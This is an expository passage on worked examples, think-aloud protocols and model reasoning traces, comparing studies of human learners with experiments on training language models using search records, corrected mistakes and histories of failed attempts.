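The researchers randomly assigned students to solve six problems or study six worked solutions, with or without the added information. They all then took the same test, which included near problems, with the same structure as the training problems, and far problems, with a new fault or a new type of circuit.

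| Training | Effort in training (1–9) | Near problems (out of 3.33) | Far problems (out of 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solving problems | 5.22 | 1.70 | 1.02 |
| Solving problems, with reasons | 5.98 | 1.68 | 1.13 |
| Worked examples | 4.01 | 2.25 | 1.40 |
| Worked examples, with reasons | 5.10 | 1.98 | 1.21 |

Students who studied worked examples did better on both near and far problems, so they had learned more than how to repeat a solution. Adding reasons to the examples made the training take more effort and did not improve scores. Students given reasons scored lower than those given plain examples, though the difference was not statistically significant.

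Van Gog and colleagues suggest that the longer text was tiring to match with the circuit diagram, or that it contained too much for beginners to handle at once. They could not test either explanation. They had planned to have students think aloud, but students in a pilot study found this so hard that the recordings were useless. Training was also very short, at three minutes a task, and with groups of about fifteen, the study could easily have missed a modest benefit.

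A second experiment in *Uncovering the problem-solving process to design effective worked examples* (Van Gog, 2006) varied the order in which students saw examples with reasons and plain examples without them. Students studied four examples and took a test, then studied four more and took another. Those who began with reasons did better on the first test. Those who then got more examples with reasons did worse on the second test than students who had plain examples throughout. Students who switched from examples with reasons to plain ones did not do significantly better than those who had plain ones throughout.

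"Better" here means more efficient, where efficiency combines test scores with how much effort students said the test took. A more efficient group may therefore have found the test easier without getting more answers right. The published article, *Effects of studying sequences of process-oriented and product-oriented worked examples* (van Gog, Paas and van Merriënboer, 2008), interprets the result as an expertise reversal, in which explanations help at first but later become unnecessary reading.

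These experiments suggest that adding reasons is not enough to fix finished solutions, but the added reasons were principles and a checking routine, not a record of somebody searching. Reasons may matter more in proofs, where no fixed routine leads to the answer. In *Reasoning and proof in geometry*, Reiss, Heinze and colleagues (2008) gave students "heuristic worked examples", which take them through the exploratory phases of finding a proof as well as the proof itself. These examples resemble the motivated proofs that Frieder and colleagues want for models. *Using worked examples for ill structured learning content* (Renkl, 2023) lists proving among the kinds of material for which researchers have successfully adapted worked examples.

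### What students seem to need besides the solution

Finished solutions teach beginners a procedure well, often better than leaving them to look for it themselves. This is a real problem for the view that people learn to solve problems mainly by struggling with them. But finished solutions are less effective at teaching when to use the procedure. Sweller and Cooper's students had trouble as soon as the structure of the problem changed, and the students who did best in Chi's study had to work out for themselves when the procedure applied. Learning this seems to take practice, feedback or explicit help, though it is unclear from the evidence how much of each is needed.

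Giving up on an approach is harder still, and worked-example studies provide little evidence about it. Their test problems are short and usually call for a method close to one the students have just seen. On Schoenfeld's problems, students could waste twenty minutes. His evidence is less controlled but more relevant to the disagreement about search.

### Students and models

Part of this probably carries over to models, which can also learn procedures from finished examples, as Ruis and colleagues found. But the classroom results depend on conditions that don't hold for models.

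Chi's students read three examples, while a model's pretraining text contains huge numbers of solutions to related problems. A learner can't tell from a single worked algebra solution which features of the equation matter, but might be able to by comparing thousands of varied ones. Atkinson and colleagues describe an experiment in which more varied problems improved later performance for students who studied worked examples, but not for those who had to solve the problems themselves.

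A model also can't skim the way a person can, because in pretraining it has to predict every token. This is a little like Renkl's students who guessed the next step and checked. The resemblance is limited, since a model can often predict the next word of a proof from its style or from a similar proof, without having learned why the step is there.

Sweller's explanation concerns human working memory, which can hold only a few items at a time. A model can keep a whole chapter available while it works, so an explanation that is too long for a student studying a circuit diagram may not overload a model. It is also unclear whether a model counts as a beginner. It may know all the physics in the textbook before it sees the example, yet have had no practice at choosing which body to analyze in a problem with strings. The studies of expertise reversal don't cover learners like that.

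Ruan and colleagues' method of training a model on inferred thoughts is roughly parallel to the research on self-explanation. But a stronger model wrote most of the thoughts in their best result, so the learner trained on another model's explanations, which is closer to van Gog's experiment than to Chi's. Lombrozo describes a more direct comparison from research on agents trained by reward. Agents that learned to predict explanations along with the solutions to their tasks did better than agents that received the explanations as input, and they relied less on features that were easy to notice but misleading. Lombrozo points out that people and machines can both benefit from explaining, even if they do so through quite different processes.

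The biggest difference between students and models may be how much they practice. A student might solve a few hundred problems in a course, while R1-Zero made millions of attempts during training. If knowing when to use a method comes from practice with feedback, reward training provides a lot of that practice, at least for problems with checkable answers.

Some models still behave like Schoenfeld's students on research projects, which last much longer than those problems. The system that worked on the Grothendieck constant kept trying variations of a failing approach until the researchers redirected it, much as the students at first needed Schoenfeld's questions. The students eventually asked the questions themselves. The models in the Grothendieck project had already been trained, so the researchers could add advice to the instructions and notes for the next session but could not change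 the models' habits.

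## Whether speaking or writing can record thought

Schoenfeld's timelines of students relied on what the students said while they worked. If talk like this doesn't reflect thinking, the timelines show very little, and so would the recordings that Fortnow imagined making of mathematicians. The complaint that textbooks leave out the search would change too, because nobody could have written the search down if people can't put it into words.

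A think-aloud protocol is a record, collected for research, of what someone says while solving a problem. Psychologists have disagreed for decades about how much these records show about thought, partly because they have asked people for very different kinds of reports.

### What a person can report

In *Verbal Reports as Data*, Ericsson and Simon (1980) proposed that people can report whatever they are paying attention to because it is in short-term memory. It holds only a few items, perhaps four, and new items push out old ones. Some reach long-term memory, but storing something new there takes about eight to ten seconds, and later attempts to retrieve it may fail or bring back something else.

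Ericsson and Simon's later paper, *How to Study Thinking in Everyday Life* (1998), gives an example of what people say while multiplying 24 by 36 in their heads: "carry the 2", "fourteen", "one forty four", "let's see", "seven twenty". These fragments fit the usual method. Six times 4 is 24, so the person carries the 2. Six times 2 is 12, and adding the carried 2 makes 14, which gives 144. Thirty times 24 is 720, and the total is 864.

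The person doesn't say how they knew that 6 × 4 is 24. Most adults recall this in one step, so they have no intermediate results in short-term memory to report. The same is true when someone recognizes a familiar object, which can take less than a tenth of a second. A beginner may also be able to report each part of a procedure that an expert, after practice, carries out without noticing the parts.

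Ericsson and Simon distinguish three levels of verbal report:

| Level | What the speaker does | Typical instruction | Expected effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Says thoughts that are already in words | Think aloud | None |
| 2 | Puts images or other wordless thoughts into words | Think aloud | Slower, but otherwise the same |
| 3 | Selects, describes or explains thoughts | Give a reason for each move, or name every hazard while driving | The thinking may change |

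Levels 1 and 2 use the same instruction because they differ in the form of the thought. The experimenter tells people to concentrate on the task and say what they are thinking, without describing or explaining it to anyone. Ericsson and Simon recommend warm-up problems such as 24 × 36 because people, especially students, expect to have to explain themselves.

People who explain their thoughts have to unpack each one, make clear what it refers to and correct anything a listener might misunderstand. Ericsson and Simon argue that this extra work pushes people towards orderly methods that are easier to describe. People who explain a search while carrying it out may therefore search differently, and the record may look more like a rational reconstruction than a record of their usual thinking would.

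### Whether talking changes the thinking

To find out whether talking changes thinking, researchers compare people who think aloud with people who do the same task silently. In one experiment that Ericsson and Simon describe, people had to work out which feature of a pair of letters, such as size or colour, determined the right choice. The 40 who thought aloud solved as many problems as the 20 who worked silently, but took about 50% longer.

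In another comparison, Allen Newell and Simon recorded seven people thinking aloud as they looked for proofs in formal logic, and compared their steps with those of 64 people who had worked on the same two problems silently. The comparison included unsuccessful attempts, which textbooks leave out. Both groups explored essentially the same possibilities about equally often, and found the proofs at similar rates. The group that thought aloud was small, and other researchers had collected the silent data, but this is at least direct evidence that people can talk through dead ends without searching differently.

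Asking people for reasons changes what they do. In the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. People who had to give a reason for each move solved the practice puzzles in fewer moves and later did better on a harder version. In a follow-up experiment, people who stated their reasons silently also needed fewer moves than people who gave no reasons. Finding a reason seems to have helped them, whether or not they said it aloud.

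Mark Fox, Ericsson and Ryan Best (2011) combined 94 studies in *Do Procedures for Verbal Reporting of Thinking Have to Be Reactive?* On average, thinking aloud had almost no effect on performance (r = −0.03, where 0 means no effect). Describing or explaining one's thoughts improved performance, as Ericsson and Simon had predicted. All the procedures tended to slow people down. Ericsson was testing his own theory, though, and an average near zero could hide harm on some kinds of task.

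Insight problems, which seem impossible until the solver sees them differently, may be one such kind. In one example, the solver must explain how a dealer knows that a coin stamped "544 BC" is a fake. The answer is that nobody at the time could have known to count years that way. Jonathan Schooler, Stellan Ohlsson and Kevin Brooks found in *Thoughts Beyond Words* (1993) that people solved fewer insight problems when they had to put their thinking into words. Doing so did not hurt their performance in the same way on problems they could solve step by step.

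Ericsson and Simon argued that insight needs no special explanation. They cited a 1937 study of block puzzles in which people thinking aloud sometimes reported a sudden insight, but the record always showed the steps that led to it. Talking may reveal how an insight developed and also make insights less likely. A mathematician who talked continuously might therefore record more of the search but be less likely to succeed.

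### Four identical pairs of stockings

*Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) makes the best-known case against verbal reports. In one of its experiments, researchers posing as consumer surveyors laid out four identical pairs of nylon stockings in a shop and asked 52 people which was the best quality. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left.

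The researchers then asked people to explain their choices, and nobody mentioned the position of the stockings. When asked directly whether position could have made a difference, almost everyone said no, often with a worried look at the interviewer. Nisbett and Wilson weren't sure why position mattered, but they suggested that shoppers may habitually look at everything before they choose, which would favour whatever they see last.

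In another experiment, 81 students memorized pairs of words and later answered questions such as naming a detergent. The pair "ocean-moon" was meant to make them more likely to say "Tide". Across eight such cues, the share of expected answers rose from 10% to 20%. The students remembered the word pairs but hardly ever gave them as a reason. They said that Tide was the best-known detergent, or that their mothers used it.

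Some of these reasons may have been true. If 10% would have given the expected answer without the cue, then about half of the students who gave it with the cue would have done so anyway. The experiment shows that the word pairs influenced the group, but not which students they influenced. A student who said "Tide" because of the word pair would probably have given the same kind of reason as one who would have said it anyway.

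Nisbett and Wilson admit they chose situations in which they expected people to be wrong. But their own guesses about what would influence people were mostly wrong too. They discovered the position effect by accident, while trying unsuccessfully to influence shoppers with the smell of the clothes.

In experiments on choice blindness, people even explain choices they never made. In *Failure to Detect Mismatches Between Intention and Outcome in a Simple Decision Task* (2005), Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed people pairs of photographs of faces and asked which was more attractive. On some trials they used a card trick to hand over the photograph the person had rejected, then asked the person to explain the choice. People missed most of the switches. Some then gave reasons that could only apply to the rejected face, such as liking her earrings when the woman they had picked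 wore none.

### What people thought and why they acted

The shoppers in the stocking experiment had to explain their choice after making it, while the people working on logic proofs only had to say what they were thinking as they worked. Ericsson and Simon accept that people give inaccurate answers when asked to explain a choice afterwards. A person who never noticed the cause can't remember it, so they have to guess.

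No shopper could have seen the position effect anyway, because it appeared only when the researchers compared the choices of many people. A shopper could have noticed that one pair felt softer, but not that the same pair would have felt less soft on the left. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025), a philosophical reply to the stocking experiment, makes the related argument that critics of introspection have confused the causes of a decision with the process of deciding, and that only the process is a proper target of introspection.

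The two sides can interpret the results of a 1931 experiment differently. Norman Maier hung two cords from a ceiling, too far apart for anyone to hold one and reach the other, and asked people to tie them together. The hardest solution was to tie a weight to one cord and set it swinging. When people were stuck, Maier casually brushed a cord so that it swayed, and they typically found the solution within 45 seconds.

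Most said the idea had simply come to them. One, a psychology professor, described imagining monkeys swinging from trees. Even after persistent questions, fewer than a third mentioned the swaying cord. Some people had also seen a useless hint, a weight twirling on a cord, and all of them said that it had helped and that the useful hint had not. Nisbett and Wilson conclude that even the people who correctly mentioned the swaying cord may have been guessing.

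Ericsson and Simon also point out that everyone who described reaching the solution in more than one step mentioned the swaying cord, while those who described a single step did not. According to their theory, a person who recognizes a solution all at once has no intermediate steps to report. This explains the missing reports fairly well, but it also means that a protocol can have a gap exactly where the solution appears. They note similar gaps in the reports of chess grandmasters, and that people under heavy mental load tend to stop talking.

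The wording of a question matters as well as its timing. If an experimenter asks "Did you use X as a subgoal?", a person can answer yes without remembering anything. Naming X when asked which subgoals they used is better evidence, and saying "I was first trying to get X" without any prompting is better still. A general question such as "How did you do these tasks?" invites people to describe how the tasks ought to be done. When Claude was asked a question of this kind about adding 36 and 59, it described the school method.

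So a think-aloud protocol can record thoughts a person attended to, including failed attempts, but not influences the person never noticed. If the shoppers had talked the whole time, they would probably have mentioned softness and colour but never position.

### Speaking and writing

Much of the evidence that thinking aloud can record thought comes from speech, and writing seems to alter thought more. Ericsson and Simon cite a study in which people taking a creativity test gave noticeably fewer responses in writing than aloud, and different ones. Writing led them to judge and censor their ideas.

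According to Ericsson and Simon, many scientists value writing because it lets them criticize and improve an idea before showing it to anyone. Holmes thought Lavoisier had done this in his drafts. The improved version is a worse record of how the idea first looked.

People who describe something for their own later use write compactly and refer to things in ways that only they understand. Making the description clear to someone else takes more thinking. Holmes needed interviews as well as Krebs's notebooks to reconstruct Krebs's work on urea. The least edited records of search may therefore be hard for outsiders to follow, including historians and language models.

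### Five thousand attempts to make 24

Thinking aloud went out of fashion in cognitive science largely because it takes so long to analyse. *Scaling up the think-aloud method* (Wurgaft, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) showed that language models can do much of the analysis. The researchers assigned 640 people to think aloud while playing the Game of 24 and another 60 to play without this instruction. The game is a version of Countdown with four numbers and a target of 24. With 3, 3, 8 and 8, for example, a solution is 8 / (3 − 8/3).

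The researchers asked people to try to say everything that went through their minds, and the program reminded them to talk if they were too quiet. Software transcribed the recordings, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet turned each transcript into a graph of the operations the person had tried. Two of the researchers needed an average of more than eight hours each to do this for 50 attempts. At that pace, the whole collection would have taken 816 hours. Claude processed it in less than two hours at a cost of $74, though its graphs matched the researchers' graphs somewhat less closely than the two researchers' graphs matched each other.

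People who thought aloud solved 49% of the problems and those who didn't solved 53%, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.067). Those who thought aloud were also slower, at 125 seconds per problem compared with 118. The same problems tended to be hard for both groups, so thinking aloud probably didn't change how people approached them, though it may have made people slightly less successful.

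The transcripts contain information that scores don't. People solved only 20% of the problems that required division, compared with 59% of the others. Of those who failed a problem requiring division, 47% had never tried dividing, as far as the transcripts show. People rarely worked backwards. They mentioned a subgoal, such as making 12 first, in only 9% of attempts. People who set exactly one subgoal succeeded more often than those who set none (65% against 53%), but this pattern was weaker when other language models made the graphs.

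The recordings have large gaps. Wurgaft and colleagues discarded 1,240 of the 6,400 attempts, nearly a fifth, because the transcripts contained nothing relevant to the game. They analysed 4,947 attempts by 541 people. Some of the 47% may also have considered division without saying so.

In May 2026, another group asked whether researchers can use such talk to distinguish between explanations that fit a person's behaviour equally well. Suppose someone prefers a guaranteed $3,000 to an 80% chance of $4,000. They may have weighed the options and decided that the extra money wasn't worth the risk, or they may always take a guaranteed gain. The choice is the same either way, but what the person says while choosing may differ.

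In *Think-Aloud Reshapes Automated Cognitive Model Discovery Beyond Behavior*, Xie, Jagadish and colleagues (2026) used data from 72 people who thought aloud while making 19 risky choices. They had a language model write small programs to predict each person's choices. In one condition, the model saw only the person's earlier choices. In the other, it also saw what the person had said. The researchers then scored the programs on ten choices the model had not seen.

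Adding the transcripts improved the average score and produced a better-fitting program for 59.7% of people. For 69.4%, the best program came from a different family than it did without the transcripts. Many of these changes were from programs that directly compare the values of two options to programs that first combine the gains, losses and probabilities within each option. Xie and colleagues conclude that what people say reveals structure that behaviour alone does not.

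The better predictions support this conclusion more strongly than the 69.4% does. A language model can write different programs on different runs from the same data, so some people would have changed family without any transcripts, and the comparison doesn't measure how many. For roughly four people in ten, the transcripts didn't improve the fit.

The two studies suggest that people could record much of the reasoning that finished papers leave out. They can say which operations they tried, often in order and with little effect on the result. Fortnow is probably right that recordings would miss some of the most important moments, but they would still capture far more failed attempts than a finished paper does.

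### Wrong answers in people and models

A model's trace often looks like a think-aloud protocol. Li, Kargupta and colleagues compared the two in *Cognitive Foundations for Reasoning and Their Manifestation in LLMs* (2025, revised November 2026). They listed 28 elements of reasoning from cognitive science, such as logical coherence, checking a step, backtracking and awareness of one's own limits. They then used GPT-4.1 to mark where each element appeared in about 192,000 model traces and 1,346 human think-aloud transcripts.

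The comparison with people uses only a small part of the model data. The human transcripts cover 30 problems, from well-defined story problems to open-ended cases. In one open-ended case, a close friend takes a day or two to answer messages, and the task is to work out why and what to do about it. For each of these problems, Li and colleagues took one trace from each of 15 models, or 450 in total. The models were openly available and had at most 70 billion parameters, so the results may not hold for today's best models.

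The models used every element that people used, and they used 25 of the 28 more often, even after an adjustment for length. The larger difference was between right and wrong answers. The scores below run from 0 (absent) to 2 (clearly present), with the same adjustment:

| Element | People, right | People, wrong | Models, right | Models, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logical coherence | 1.81 | 1.02 | 1.94 | 1.76 |
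| Checking a step | 0.55 | 0.32 | 0.79 | 0.21 |
| Judging overall progress | 0.69 | 0.56 | 1.06 | 0.46 |
| Backtracking | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.34 | 0.13 |

When people got a problem right, their talk scored 77% higher for coherence than when they got it wrong. Model traces were almost equally coherent either way. People also commented more on their own limits when they were getting a problem wrong, for example by saying they weren't good at this type of problem.

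Li and colleagues suggest that people's talk becomes muddled when their thinking does, while a model may write consistent text by default. This is plausible, but the human result has other possible explanations. People who made little effort would tend to produce both muddled talk and wrong answers. GPT-4.1 also judged whether the answers were right, and for open-ended problems it compared them with an answer written by Claude Sonnet 4.5. A muddled response may have seemed wrong partly because it was hard to follow.

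On these 30 problems, wrong model traces did contain much less checking and backtracking than right ones. But in the larger collection, backtracking was associated with wrong answers on problems that have a standard procedure, so a reader can't treat backtracking as a sign that an answer is right.

People talked more about their goals and limits on open-ended problems, which have no clear procedure, than on well-defined ones. Models instead wrote less about their goals and limits on open-ended problems, and did much less checking. Li and colleagues think this may come from training on problems with checkable answers, where a model can verify its work by recalculating.

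Models most often began by working towards a solution, a little like Schoenfeld's students, who read a problem and quickly picked an approach. Successful traces, however, tended to start by picking out the relevant facts. When Li and colleagues gave models written guidance based on the order of steps in successful traces, the strongest five gained 9.7 percentage points on open-ended problems, but the weakest five lost accuracy on average across all types of problem.

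### The trace and the answer that follows it

A reasoning model often follows its trace with a short solution, which differs from the trace much as a printed proof differs from scratch work. In *Cognitive Profiling of LRMs' Reasoning Traces Using Bloom's Taxonomy*, Zoumpoulidi, Paraskevopoulos and Potamianos (2026) compared the two for seven models on about 3,100 mathematics problems. Another language model divided each text into steps and labelled them using Bloom's taxonomy, a scheme from education that sorts thinking into remembering, understanding, applying, analysing, evaluating and creating. Its labels agreed closely with those of two people who checked a sample.

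Evaluating, which includes checking and criticizing, made up 18.8% of the steps in traces but 5.4% in final answers. Applying a procedure made up 33.9% of the steps in traces and 44.9% in final answers. Applying a procedure and remembering together accounted for nearly three quarters of the steps in final answers. Training a model only on such answers would expose it to far less checking than training it on the traces.

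Zoumpoulidi and colleagues say that traces more closely resemble thinking aloud, because they include deliberation and reconsidered assumptions. But much of the evaluation comes near the end, often after the model has found its answer. In one trace in the paper, the model calculates a mechanic's revenue on two days as $520 and $480, and subtracts to get $40. It then repeats the same sums as a double-check and confirms the answer. This is evaluation, but not the kind that leads someone to give up an approach.

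The pattern of steps gives only a modest clue about whether an answer is right. Zoumpoulidi and colleagues trained a simple statistical model to predict correctness from the length of a trace and the types of steps in it. Given one right and one wrong trace, the model would rank the right one higher about 68% of the time, compared with 61% using length alone. Moving from applying a procedure to evaluating the result was associated with right answers, and going back and forth between analysing and evaluating with wrong ones.

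### What the resemblance leaves open

Both comparisons classify what models write, so neither shows whether the writing is faithful to how the model reached its answer. "Let me double-check" gets the same label whether the check could have changed the answer or the answer was already fixed. Separate tests look for early commitment, for example by probing the model's internal activity or editing its written steps.

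Records of people thinking aloud, called protocols, also needed support from other evidence. Ericsson and Simon treated what people said as data that a theory has to explain, along with their moves, timing and mistakes, and did not assume that it described their thinking accurately. They trusted a protocol more when it fitted this other evidence and when people who worked silently performed about as well as those who talked.

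Comparing performance with and without verbalized reasoning shows different things for people and models. If people perform equally well in silence, that suggests talking didn't change their thinking much, since they can keep thinking without speaking. A model that skips its trace has to answer almost at once, so equal performance suggests that it didn't need the trace. A drop in accuracy suggests that writing the trace helped, but it doesn't suggest that the model reached its answer by the steps it wrote, because writing also allows extra computation.

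## Whether records of failed attempts help a learner

People can describe many of their failed attempts, but others may not learn from reading the descriptions. Researchers can test this by comparing a model that is given records of failures with one that isn't. Some have included the records in a model's training text, and others have given them to a trained model as notes for a task.

### One puzzle, written two ways

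Take a small game of Countdown with the numbers 2, 3 and 5 and a target of 10. A clean solution has two steps: 2 + 3 = 5, then 5 + 5 = 10. *A Measure-Theoretic Analysis of Reasoning in Transformers* (2026) prints the record that a simple search program produces for the same puzzle. In plain words, it goes like this:

1. Try 2 × 5 = 10. That leaves 3 and 10.
2. 3 + 10 = 13 misses, and so does 10 − 3 = 7. Go back to the start.
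3. Try 2 × 3 = 6. That leaves 5 and 6.
4. 5 + 6 = 11 misses, and so does 6 − 5 = 1. Go back to the start.
5. Try 2 + 3 = 5. That leaves 5 and 5.
6. 5 + 5 = 10. Solved.

The program follows each choice to its end before trying another. The dead ends are real but not much like a person's, since many people would start by adding the three numbers.

In *Stream of Search (SoS)*, Gandhi, Lee and colleagues (2024) trained two small models from scratch on 500,000 puzzles with four numbers each. They trained one on clean solutions and the other on search records from programs that used 12 different strategies, none of them especially good. About 43% of those searches never reached the target, so the second model got only 285,000 solved puzzles, compared with 500,000 for the first. It still solved 51.27% of new puzzles, while the model trained on clean solutions solved 25.73%. After further training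 that rewarded correct answers, the search-trained models solved 36% of the previously unsolved puzzles, including some that none of the programs had solved.

The comparison wasn't quite even, though, because the search-trained model could try many combinations in one response, whereas the other model had learned to write a single solution and stop.

Qin, Alvarez-Melis and colleagues (2025), in *To Backtrack or Not to Backtrack*, equalized the computation both kinds of model used at test time. The model trained on clean solutions used its share to make many separate attempts, and was scored as correct if any of them was right. On Countdown, it now beat the search-trained model at every level of computation. On hard Sudoku puzzles, with only about 20 of the 81 cells filled in, the search-trained model did better.

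Qin and colleagues found two reasons for the Countdown result. First, the search-trained model had copied the program's search patterns, including the bad ones, so it made the most mistakes on the puzzles where the program had. Enlarging it from 3 million to 144 million parameters didn't help, because it was already close to the program's success rate of 57%. The model trained on clean solutions had no such patterns to copy and solved most puzzles in fewer than ten attempts. Second, spelling out every step seemed to make the model less likely to do any of the work internally. When the researchers left one intermediate step out of the search records, the model did about as well as the one trained on clean solutions.

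Starting over works less well in Sudoku, because a solution takes dozens of choices that depend on each other. The program that wrote the Sudoku records also solved 98% of its puzzles, so imitating it did little to limit a model's performance.

After reward training, the search-trained model solved nearly 70% of the Countdown test puzzles, far more than the program it had learned from. The other model got much better at its first attempt, but its attempts became so alike that additional ones stopped helping. This agrees with the later results from Gandhi's group on Llama. A record of poor search may therefore be worth training on, as long as the model later gets the chance to depart from it.

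### Mistakes with the correction attached

A shorter kind of record shows a single mistake and its correction. *Learning From Mistakes Makes LLM Better Reasoner* (2023) added such corrections to the worked solutions used for fine-tuning, and accuracy rose for all five models tested. Accuracy was still higher with corrections when the training sets with and without them had the same number of tokens. For the strongest model, a 70-billion-parameter Llama, the gain was a little over one percentage point on each task.

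In a follow-up to their work on computer-generated word problems, Ye and colleagues included mistakes followed by their corrections in the pretraining data. They suspected that models seldom learn to correct themselves midway because writers delete the errors they notice. If a problem gives X = 3 + 2 and Y = X + 2, one of their solutions might start to define Y, break off because X isn't known yet, and define X instead.

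Even when a model's training text had an error inserted before about half of the steps, the model rarely made errors of its own and usually corrected those it did make. It was also more accurate than a model trained on the same amount of error-free text, and within a reasonable range, accuracy rose as more errors were added.

Ye and colleagues also studied detecting mistakes separately from correcting them. A model trained only on correct solutions needed very little extra training to detect errors with over 99% accuracy. But light fine-tuning to teach such a model to correct its errors hardly improved its accuracy. Fine-tuning all of its weights did work, given enough examples, though this is close to more pretraining. These results are some of the best evidence that omissions from pretraining text can be hard to make up for later, at least for small models and one type of mistake.

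The study is weaker evidence that developers need to collect real mistakes. It also tested fake ones, made by taking a correct solution, inserting a step from later in it, and then correcting that to the right step. These worked nearly as well as carefully designed errors, and a developer could add them to any finished solution without knowing what its author got wrong. But they only imitate taking steps in the wrong order, not spending a week on a hopeless approach.

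### Fifty problems, solved by people and by a model

Du, Kisačanin and colleagues compared reasoning written by people with reasoning written by a model in *The Challenge of Teaching Reasoning to LLMs Without RL or Distillation* (July 2025). They collected long solutions to 50 competition problems from QwQ-32B-Preview, a reasoning model, and from volunteers who had competed in mathematics. They then fine-tuned a base model, Qwen2.5-32B, on each set separately and tested it on 256 other competition problems.

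| Training examples | Correct on one attempt | Correct by majority of 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 20 traces from the reasoning model | 17.1% | 27.7% |
| 50 traces from the reasoning model | 19.3% | 33.6% |
| 50 of its traces with wrong final answers | 21.2% | 33.6% |
| 50 human solutions, first version | 5.5% | 15.2% |
| 50 human solutions, fourth version | 4.5% | 13.3% |
| 4,953 ordinary model solutions, each merged with a failed attempt | 11.1% | 15.2% |
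| None (a larger model without long reasoning, for comparison) | 11.7% | 16.1% |

A model trained on twenty traces beat a model more than twice its size. Training on solutions written by human volunteers worked badly, although these were about as detailed as the traces and nearly as long. The volunteers produced four versions, the first of which recorded their thinking in great detail. They then added labelled stages such as "But wait...", then special cases, and finally rearranged the steps into the order in which someone might discover them. None of these revisions worked better than the first version.

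Du and colleagues note that people usually solve a problem first and write it up afterwards, which hides how they found the solution. The fourth version was meant to fix this, but it rearranged a finished solution into a plausible order of discovery, which is another rational reconstruction. Since none of these texts recorded a search, we can't conclude that human records of search are useless for training. The reasoning model, in contrast, wrote its traces before it had an answer on the page.

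Other differences could also explain the result. Several people wrote the human set in different styles, which Du and colleagues think made it harder to learn from. QwQ belongs to the same family as the base model, so its traces may have been closer to what the base model could already write. A fairer test would train on transcripts of people thinking aloud, like those from the Game of 24, preferably with enough problems from each person to keep the style consistent. Du and colleagues didn't try this, but they remain optimistic that carefully prepared human reasoning could work.

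Why the traces helped is still unclear. They worked about as well without phrases such as "but wait", and also with wrong final answers, much as in the experiment with Llama and Countdown. Having another model merge a real failed attempt into a correct solution didn't help. Ye and colleagues had success with fake mistakes, but on far simpler problems and in pretraining. On competition problems, dead ends added afterwards seem to help less than those the solver ran into.

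### Notes for the next researcher

A trained model can also read about earlier failures just before it starts work. In *The Last Human-Written Paper*, Liu, Pei and colleagues (2026) take up Medawar's complaint about scientific papers and propose replacing the paper with a structured package of files. The package contains the claims and the reasoning behind them, the code with all its settings, the raw results, and a branching history of what the researchers tried, including dead ends and what they learned from them.

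They argue that papers omit ordinary details as well as failures. Experts listed 8,921 requirements for reproducing 23 machine learning papers, and the papers fully specified only 45.4% of them. Many of the gaps were missing settings, such as a learning rate, which researchers can report without revealing anything about their search.

The distinction matters for the headline results. Liu and colleagues had a model answer 450 questions, either from the structured package or from the paper and its code. Accuracy rose from 72.4% to 93.7%. Weighting each type of question by its number shows where the 21.3 points came from:

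| Type of question | Number | Paper and code | Structured package | Contribution to the gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Results and methods | 300 | 80.8% | 95.6% | 9.9 points |
| Settings and other details | 115 | 67.8% | 92.6% | 6.3 points |
| Failed approaches | 35 | 15.7% | 81.4% | 5.1 points |

About a quarter of the gain therefore came from questions about failure. That part was nearly inevitable, because the model with the paper had nowhere to look up the answers. Much of the first row comes from tasks that never had a published paper, so a model wrote a substitute.

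The researchers then had two agents try to reproduce results from 15 papers. The agent given the structured package succeeded on 64.4% of the work, weighted by difficulty, and the agent given the paper and code succeeded on 57.4%. This result provides almost no evidence about the value of recording failed attempts, because the source papers rarely recorded any. Liu and colleagues attribute the gain mainly to settings that the papers had left out. The test also probably favoured the packages, because they drew on the experts' lists of requirements and a judge graded the agents against requirements from the same benchmark.

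### A head start, and sometimes a rut

Only the last experiment really tests a record of failure. Two agents tried to improve on a reference solution to each of five open-ended machine learning tasks, with eight hours and up to $50 for each run. Both had the reference solution and its code. One also had a paper-style account of the solution, and the other had a history compiled from earlier agents' runs. Liu and colleagues removed every attempt that had beaten the reference, so neither agent could copy a better answer.

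The agent with the history made a useful first move sooner on all five tasks. On one, it decided after 9 minutes to write a library of code by hand, while the other agent took more than six and a half hours to reach the same idea. On another, the history marked an approach as a dead end. The agent without the history tried that approach after 19 minutes, gave up, and tried it again at 350 minutes, apparently having lost track of the first failure. The system that worked on the Grothendieck constant similarly lost track of its own results.

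By the end, however, the agent with the history was ahead on only three of the five tasks. On one of the other two, it stuck with a design recommended in the history, while the agent without the history kept redesigning and came up with the idea of compressing the input, which was not in the history. On the other, the agent with the history worked through the alternatives listed there, none of which beat a simpler design. The agent without the history spent its eight hours tuning one design and got the better result.

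Liu and colleagues repeated these two tasks with Claude Sonnet 4.5 instead of the newer Sonnet 4.6, and the agent with the history did better on both. They suggest that a record helps most when the model reading it couldn't have come up with much beyond it. This is plausible, but it rests on two tasks, and chance could easily produce a reversal like this in such long runs. If they are right, a history of failures by today's models could hold back next year's. They propose labelling each failure with the model that produced it, as a cue for when a stronger model should try again.

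Even this experiment doesn't isolate the effect of recording failures, because the history also included partial successes and practical tips, and the idea that saved six hours was a tip. The retried dead end is a better example of how a record of failure can help. A cleaner comparison would give a third agent the same history with only the dead ends deleted.

A record of failed attempts could save a lot. In 24,008 earlier runs on tasks of this kind, failed runs accounted for 90.2% of the cost. But nobody knows how much of that cost it would save, because an agent that avoids one known dead end may just run into another.

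### Keeping the failures in mathematics

Some mathematicians have begun keeping such records too. *AI co-mathematician* (Zheng, von Glehn and colleagues, 2026) describes Google DeepMind's workspace of the same name, where a mathematician directs several agents working on a problem. The workspace stores failed lines of work permanently.

Marc Lackenby used a system of AI agents to work on an open question about finite groups. A presentation describes a group by generators and the relations they satisfy. For instance, one generator a with the relation a² = 1 gives a group of two elements, and dropping the relation makes the group infinite. The question was whether every finite group has a presentation in which dropping any one relation makes the group infinite. One agent wrote a proof and another found a flaw in it, so the system marked the proof as incorrect. Lackenby read the proof and the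 objection, thought the strategy was very clever, and saw how to fill the gap. The completed proof shows that every finite group has such a presentation.

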